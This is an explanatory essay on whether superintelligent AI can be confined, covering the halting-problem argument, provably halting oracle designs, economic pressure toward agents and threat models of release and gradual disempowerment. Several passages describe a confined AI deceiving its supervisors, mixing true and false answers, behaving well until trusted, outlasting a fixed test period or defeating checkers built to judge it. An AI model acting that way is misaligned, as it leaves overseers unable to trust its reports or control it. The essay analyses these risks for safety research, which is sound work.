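The argument starts from a result that Alan Turing proved in 1936. Some computer programs eventually finish and others run forever. Turing showed that no single program can examine every other program and its input and always say correctly which will happen. Computer scientists call this the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues turn it into a question about harm:

1. Suppose somebody has written a checker that always says correctly whether a given program will harm people.
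2. Take any program T, running in isolation so that it can't harm anyone.
3. Write a new program that runs T and, if T finishes, does something harmful.
4. The new program harms people if T finishes, and otherwise it doesn't.
5. Ask the checker about the new program. "Harmful" means that T finishes, and "harmless" means that T runs forever.
6. The checker has now solved the halting problem for T, and it could do the same for any other program. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the checker can't exist.

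*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program whose safety nobody can currently judge. The program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has proved or refuted it, so nobody knows whether the program will ever open the safe.

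Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, which would make checking the machine as hard as checking every program. One of them, Iyad Rahwan, says in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that in practice, someone watching the checker might not know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped in order to contain the machine.

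### Designs that the proof leaves open

The theorem covers arbitrary programs, but engineers usually want to know about a particular one, as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge points out in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. Developers could also build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Even Yampolskiy, who doubts that confinement can last, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof works only for arbitrary programs.

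Suppose an oracle may recommend one of 32 alloys. A short program between the AI and the screen waits ten minutes, then shows the AI's choice if it is a whole number from 1 to 32 and an error message otherwise. An engineer can prove that this program always finishes and never shows anything else. She can prove this without knowing whether the AI would ever finish, because the program stops waiting after ten minutes.

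Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, recommend building AI systems from parts with proven properties and ensuring that they always stop. A neural network that produces one answer of limited length already stops. In principle, supervisors could test it on every possible question, but there are 2^4,000 possible 500-character questions, a number with more than 1,200 digits. A more practical design uses a filter to replace bad answers with a harmless default, although someone must define what counts as bad. In their 2024 preprint, Melo and colleagues add that a network run in a loop as an agent is no longer guaranteed to stop unless a counter ends the loop. The halting argument is therefore weaker against an oracle than against an agent.

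The proof also has little to do with the main danger of an oracle, because it treats harm as a single operation that the program carries out. An oracle does harm when an engineer reads "number 17" and builds a bridge from the wrong alloy. A solution to the halting problem wouldn't prevent that. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that a powerful AI could find the proof that a system meets its specification, so people would need to understand only the specification and the proof checker. But nobody knows how to write a specification for "does not mislead the engineer".

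Undecidability matters more when supervisors ask the AI for software. Pérez-Acle shows that watching a program can confirm that it has broken a rule, but can't confirm that it never will. A gatekeeper can still accept only the kinds of programs it can check and refuse the rest. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's core, already does this. Limiting how long a program can run also makes it possible to determine whether it will break a rule within that time, but a checker that is always right will sometimes need about as long as the limit itself.

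Pérez-Acle tested time-limited checks on 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one among those whose behaviour could be determined. But Pérez-Acle also generated programs that run a checker on themselves and then do the opposite of its verdict. Every checker that stopped before the time limit was wrong about the program written to defeat it. Short tests may therefore be good at finding an honest AI's mistakes but poor at stopping an AI that has information about the test.

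*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) claims that no universal procedure for certifying highly capable AI systems can be infallible, complete and tractable all at once. Supervisors can give up completeness by rejecting some safe systems, but Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that the remaining systems would be very useful. Formal verification works for tightly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but the researchers think people will want superintelligent machines for problems like epidemics and climate change, which don't fit such restrictions.

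### Why use an oracle when agents do more?

An oracle can tell a firm which alloy to buy, while an agent can also compare suppliers, place the order and book the freezer test. The writer Gwern argued in 2016 that this gives people a strong economic reason to build agents even if safe oracles exist. An oracle might also advise its owner to use it as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the AI is one of its owner's most valuable resources, so the best plan it can find may involve using it that way.

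In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) modelled economic growth up to 2045 with AI agents and with AI tools that only assist people. The economy with agents grew 3.8 percentage points faster each year on average, with a median difference of 2.6 points. This is partly because the model limits growth in the tools-only economy by the size of the human population. Sytsma also assumes that the agents are safe. He estimates that forgoing agents would make economic sense only if it brought other benefits, such as safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP. A government that feared a catastrophe might accept that loss, but a single company has less reason to, because it would bear the cost of forgoing agents while everyone shared the benefit.

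AI companies are already moving in this direction. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that companies build agents because users want them.

### Byrnes's defence of oracles

*In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, answers the competition argument. Byrnes assumed that researchers could build a safe and capable oracle, and asked whether it would be worth having. He argued that if the oracle wasn't powerful enough, people could ask it how to build a better oracle or a safe agent, and make the changes themselves.

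Byrnes also argued that safe agents wouldn't end the competition. A cautious agent will usually achieve less than a reckless one, so at some point society has to agree not to build the more powerful but less safe system. Oracles are a good place to stop because the rule that advanced AIs may not "do anything except output pixels onto a screen" is simple, and outside inspectors would find it easier to check than a rule about how much impact an agent may have. Byrnes also expected a rogue employee to find it harder to turn an oracle into a dangerous agent than to remove the restraints from an existing agent.

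That last point is weak for today's language models, because a programmer can turn one into an agent by running it in a loop and connecting it to tools. The rule would also ban products that people like. Byrnes agreed that a phone assistant becomes an agent once it can call an ambulance as well as report the weather. A commenter added that removing the human is an advantage in high-frequency trading, because people react too slowly.

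Supervisors can test an alloy overnight, but if they ask an oracle to design a more capable successor, they may have no way to tell whether the design contains a flaw that will matter in two years. If the oracle slants the design, its influence extends beyond its confinement as soon as someone builds the successor. Byrnes added a note in 2022 that the post contains errors and no longer reflects his thinking.

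### Other people's AIs

Even if one organisation keeps its AI confined, others may release theirs. Kaj Sotala, who studies risks from advanced AI, made this point in a 2018 comment on *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk*. Suppose ten organisations each have a dangerous AI, and each has a 90% chance of keeping it confined for a year. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is about 35%.

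*Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) lists reasons why owners might free a confined AI on purpose. They might want to make money, keep up with competitors, commit a crime, or give the AI its freedom on ethical grounds. They might also become confident that it is safe, or be close to death and willing to risk anything. Stronger confinement wouldn't prevent these releases, because the owners control the confinement.

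Sotala also describes an AI that stays in its box but is effectively in control. It only advises a company, but its advice has never been wrong, so no manager wants to risk their job by going against it. Nobody has to intend this outcome. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, quoted in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, argue that people could gradually lose influence as machines become more competitive at work and decision-making, even if no AI seeks power.

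Byrnes saw a growing consensus that people should always stay involved in what advanced AIs do. A commenter on the same post warned that keeping people technically involved may not make much difference in practice. A rule that people must make the final decision wouldn't help much if they always approved what the AI recommended.

### What a hostile adviser would give away

Even if no competitor releases an AI and the confinement works, the supervisors may get nothing useful from the confined AI. *An AI-in-a-box success model*, a 2022 forum post, defends confinement but treats this as its most serious problem. The post argues that if the confined AI would rather see the world ruled by another AI than by its operators, everything it says will be unhelpful and manipulative.

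Limiting a confined AI to short answers doesn't stop it from deceiving its engineers, because an AI that can say only "yes" or "no" can still choose the wrong one. It could mix true and false answers so that they were no more informative than a coin toss. It wouldn't lie every time, since the engineers could then reverse its answers. Engineers who realised that the answers were uninformative would ignore the AI and lose only what they had spent on it, but engineers who trusted it could lose much more.

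Independent checks help only if the AI offers something worth checking. Supervisors can test a proposed alloy in a freezer and reject it if it fails, but the test can't make a hostile AI propose a good one. They could reward the AI for answers that pass, but this works only if the AI wants the reward more than it wants the supervisors to fail.

The post therefore considers motives that would make a confined AI useful without making it fully trustworthy. One is myopia, or caring only about the current episode's reward, which Cohen and colleagues build into their AI. The other is what the post calls "reverse alignment". A reversely aligned AI may not share its operators' values, but it strongly prefers that they stay in power rather than lose it to another AI, and it won't take large risks to gain power for itself. Such an AI would have a reason to help its operators prevent a takeover, but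 it might still manipulate them when this was easy.

| What the AI wants | What supervisors can expect | What confinement adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another AI to take over from its supervisors | Useless or harmful answers | Blocks other ways of doing harm, but doesn't improve the answers |
| The highest reward in the current episode | Answers that score well, which are good where tests are good | Keeps it from seizing control of its reward |
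| Its supervisors to stay in power rather than another AI | Useful help against a takeover, with some manipulation | Makes manipulation harder, so that honest help is more attractive |
| Whatever its supervisors want | Honest help | Protection against mistakes |

Confinement is most valuable in the two middle cases. The post argues that these motives may be easier to train than a full set of human values, partly because small errors matter less in an AI that never leaves its box. But it doesn't identify a specific goal that would produce reverse alignment, and a commenter pointed out that nobody knows how to verify myopia. Supervisors also can't rely on good behaviour to tell the cases apart, since a hostile AI could give excellent answers until they trusted it with something important. (The predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose would avoid hostile motives by having no preferences,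 if training works as they hope.)

The post recommends that people make the long-term plans and ask a myopic AI only for technical pieces that they can test quickly. Its example, which the author admits is a bad plan, starts with a program that predicts share prices. The operators use it to make $100 billion, then set up an intelligence agency with ten times the budget of the US National Security Agency. They ask the AI for unknown software flaws that let them spy on everyone who might build a dangerous AI. Quick tests could confirm that the trading program makes money and that the flaws are real, but even if every answer was correct, the result would be a private group with enormous power and no public oversight.

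### A few questions for a limited time

Some defenders want an oracle only for a short period. In a reply to Sotala, another commenter claimed that everyone who had done useful work on oracles thought it would be disastrous if several organisations had one for long, and was really asking what a group could achieve if it had the only oracle for six months. Sotala answered that four leading papers on confinement, published between 2010 and 2016, didn't mention this. The commenter replied that researchers avoided saying so publicly because it sounds too much like "trust us, you need to let us run the universe".

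A less ambitious plan would use those months mainly to make AI safer. A commenter on the box post thought a myopic oracle was promising for speeding up safety research but potentially dangerous in many other roles. The post warns against asking how to build an AI that shares human values, because this isn't a narrow question whose answer can be tested quickly. Supervisors could instead ask for an input that makes another model break its safety rules, then test the input on that model. They could also ask for a bug in the software that guards the box. A confirmed bug is useful even if the AI that found it is hostile, but a report that there are no bugs is only weak evidence that the software is secure.

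Suppose a law made developers wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The wait wouldn't in itself confine the model, but a developer could use the time to question it in confinement. If supervisors asked one question at a time, and each took three days from approval to test result, they would have time for 20 to 30 questions.

A waiting period required by law would partly answer Sotala's objection, because it would apply to every developer the law covers, not only the most careful one. Developers in other countries could carry on unless their governments passed similar laws. The wait would also delay the use Byrnes considered so valuable, asking an oracle to help design its successor. That delay seems sensible, since supervisors could spend it asking the model questions whose answers they can test, before they rely on it for designs they have no way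 to test.

A wait of sixty to ninety days may not be enough to determine the model's goals. A hostile model with access to the end date would have a strong incentive to answer honestly until then. The developer could make this strategy harder by withholding the date and extending the wait if tests raise concerns. But each extension would be more expensive if a commercial rival finished its own wait on time.
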